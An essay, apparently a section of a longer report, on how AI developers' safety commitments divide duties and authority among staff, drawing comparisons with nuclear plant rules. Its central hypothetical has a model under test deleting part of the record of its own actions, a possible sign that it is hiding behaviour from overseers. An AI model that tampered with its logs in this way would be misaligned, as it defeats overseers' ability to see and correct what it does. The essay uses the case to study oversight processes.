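In March 2026 Mint ran a Bloomberg Opinion column with a rough count of safety staff at AI developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to give figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 per cent.

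The figure could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included some people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary research fellows, and outsiders who look for flaws for rewards. But it would have missed employees whose online profiles do not mention safety.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but gave no numbers of their own. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. The company replied that this figure "materially understates" the number of staff whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function".

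Anthropic has a reasonable point, because most of the people who keep a nuclear reactor safe also work outside a safety department, running the controls, mending the pumps and training the operators. A company with a large safety team that nobody consults could be more dangerous than one with a small team and careful engineers. Still, INSAG wanted large organisations to have an independent safety unit as well as careful staff everywhere else. Outsiders also cannot check whether safety is part of every team's work. It would help to know how many people have a safety duty in their job description, and how many can delay a release.

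Sharing a duty widely can also weaken it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer who knows she is the only person looking at an alarm checks it nine times out of ten. If ten engineers receive the same alarm, each may assume that somebody else will check it, and so check it only one time in ten. If they decide independently, nobody will check about 35 per cent of the alarms, compared with 10 per cent when the single engineer was responsible. The group misses fewer alarms than she did only if each member checks more than about one in five.

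A shared duty tends to go undone when people know that others have it too but cannot see whether anyone has acted. OpenAI's rule for suspected breaches of its most important security boundaries is to alert its safety, security and research teams. That helps if one named person on duty has to act and the others assist, but it could do harm if each team assumes the other two are dealing with it. Kroll and colleagues describe a sensible arrangement from research on unusually reliable organisations, in which safety duties are spread widely but it is clear who decides.

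### An unexplained result two days before a release

Suppose an engineer is running the last safety tests on a new model two days before its planned release. In three of 200 runs, the model deletes part of the record of its actions. This could be a fault in the test software or a sign that the model is hiding something. Finding out would take about four days.

Under rules like those of a nuclear plant, an employee who gets a worrying result when testing a model has to stop the test, record the result and report it to a named person. She does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, or even decide whether it is, and her responsibility ends once she has made the report.

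The engineer can also constrain other people's decisions to some extent. If the company has a written rule against releasing while a result of this kind is unexplained, the release has to wait. An independent safety unit examines the result and reports to senior management. A manager who still wants to release on Friday must request an exception and explain why it would be safe. Although the engineer started the process, nobody can fairly accuse her of blocking the release out of stubbornness, because the rule requires the delay.

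That also protects her, as do laws such as the US ban on nuclear employers punishing staff for raising safety concerns. If the company grants the exception and the model later does harm, the record will show who knew what and who decided.

All this depends on somebody having written the limit beforehand. If nobody anticipated that a model might delete its records, the engineer has to rely on a general power to stop unsafe work and on her own courage to use it. AI developers would have to set some of their limits with much less evidence than reactor engineers, who can base many of theirs on physics and long experience. Developers would also soon abandon a limit that delayed every release over a broken test script.

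Now suppose she works at Anthropic, under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy does not require her to do anything. Staff may report a suspected breach, but she has only a strange result and no reason yet to think that anyone has broken a rule. The most suitable route may be the one Anthropic announced in March 2026 for informal inquiries about possible breaches. She could ask whether releasing the model before anyone has explained the result would break the policy.

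The answer is unclear. In the policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of highly trusted and capable models make a strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Deleted records would weaken such an argument. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but says it cannot guarantee that it will. For its own part, it plans to describe its models' tendencies and the overall risk in its Risk Reports.

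An individual employee cannot make binding decisions under Anthropic's policy. If she reports a suspected breach, the company has to investigate, but it can release the model before the investigation ends. She could take the result to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can stop the release jointly with the chief executive. Anthropic also says it can pause development whenever it thinks it should, but that decision belongs to the company, so an employee who wants a release stopped has to persuade someone senior.

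An employee's protection from retaliation has a similar gap. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against people who report breaches of the policy, and California's law protects certain staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. An unexplained result might not count as any of these, so an employee may not be well protected until she has good evidence of wrongdoing, even though a warning would be most useful earlier.

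The comparison covers only what Anthropic has promised in public. The company may well have stricter internal rules for releases, and a sensible manager might simply postpone the launch. The comparison also shows that the RSP gives the engineer hardly any duty and very little power. A vague duty would come instead from colleagues, if they said after an accident that safety was part of everyone's work and that she should have pushed harder.

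One of Anthropic's plans could both help and worry her. For models that can automate AI research, the company intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". Such a system might detect the deleted records even if she said nothing, but it would also monitor her, much as Henriqson and colleagues describe. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry extend this kind of control to everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". If a developer did that, junior staff would not be the only ones monitored.

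### Resignation

If the engineer thinks the release is wrong and it goes ahead, she can resign. Several people at AI developers did so in 2026 after losing confidence in their employers. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February. According to Mint, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI early in the year and warned that it was designing its models to hold users' attention at the expense of their welfare. David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn and blamed its culture.

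Resignation can carry weight with outsiders because the person resigning usually gives something up, but it is a poor safeguard. If an engineer resigns over an odd result, the company can still release the model the next day, with one fewer person who understands that result. Over time, a company that loses its most worried employees may hear fewer internal objections and take this as a sign that things are improving.

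Employees who resign may still be unable to make their evidence public, because confidentiality agreements can prevent them from describing particular tests or decisions. Hitzig warned about an identifiable practice that researchers could investigate. The passage from Sharma's letter mentions no particular decision, so outsiders can learn that a senior safety researcher was unhappy, but not what the company should change.

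Staff have sometimes achieved more by acting together than alone. Former employees' complaints helped get OpenAI's whistleblowing policy published. In 2023, staff brought Sam Altman back as chief executive by threatening to resign en masse, although they did not use that power to stop a dangerous model.

A company that relies on resignations as its last safeguard puts about as much of the burden on individual staff as it can. An employee who resigns gives up her salary and perhaps her career in the field, and the decision she objected to still stands.

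### Which commitments shift the burden

A safety commitment shifts a vague burden onto individual staff if it makes them responsible for a task they can never finish and doesn't give them matching authority. The table applies this test to the main examples.

| Commitment | Who has the duty | Can they tell when they have met it? | What power comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSAG's questioning attitude, taken alone | Every worker | No | None specified |
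| A nuclear plant's operating limit | Licensed operators and their managers | Yes | Shutting down the reactor |
| Anthropic: decisions about models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Mostly | Stopping a release |
| Anthropic: reports of breaches | Nobody, since reporting is optional | Not applicable | Starting an investigation |
| OpenAI: pause after a serious alarm unless it proves false within 30 minutes | The teams that receive the alarm | Yes, if one person is in charge | Pausing the work |
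| EU code: a "reasoned and balanced approach" to risk | The company, through the staff responsible for risk | No | Whatever the company gives them |
| White House accord: controls and audits | The company | Partly, because the audits have no finishing date | Hiring auditors and fixing faults |
| Safety as part of every team's work | Unclear | No | Unclear |

Most of AI developers' written safety commitments place duties on the company, its leaders or its auditors rather than on individual staff, who have more options than obligations. But staff also have little power, so a company that informally expects everyone to look after safety is asking for more than its published rules give them the power to do.

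It is unclear whether the European code shifts the burden onto staff. Its measure on risk culture places the legal duty on the company, but a company could pass the vague part on to its risk staff by only telling them to be "balanced". Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, cite a warning by Grote and Weichbrodt that putting safety culture into regulations may make high-risk organisations less safe, because trying to understand the concept distracts from more tangible problems. The code's more specific indicators reduce that danger. If a company has to survey its staff, reward people who slow things down for good reasons and show what it did about their reports, most of the work falls on managers.

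OpenAI's 30-minute rule shows that a company can ask a great deal of individuals without being vague. The person on duty may have to halt an expensive training run in the middle of the night, but she knows when her responsibility begins, what she has to do and how long she has. If the alarm turns out to be false, she can cite the rule to justify halting the run.
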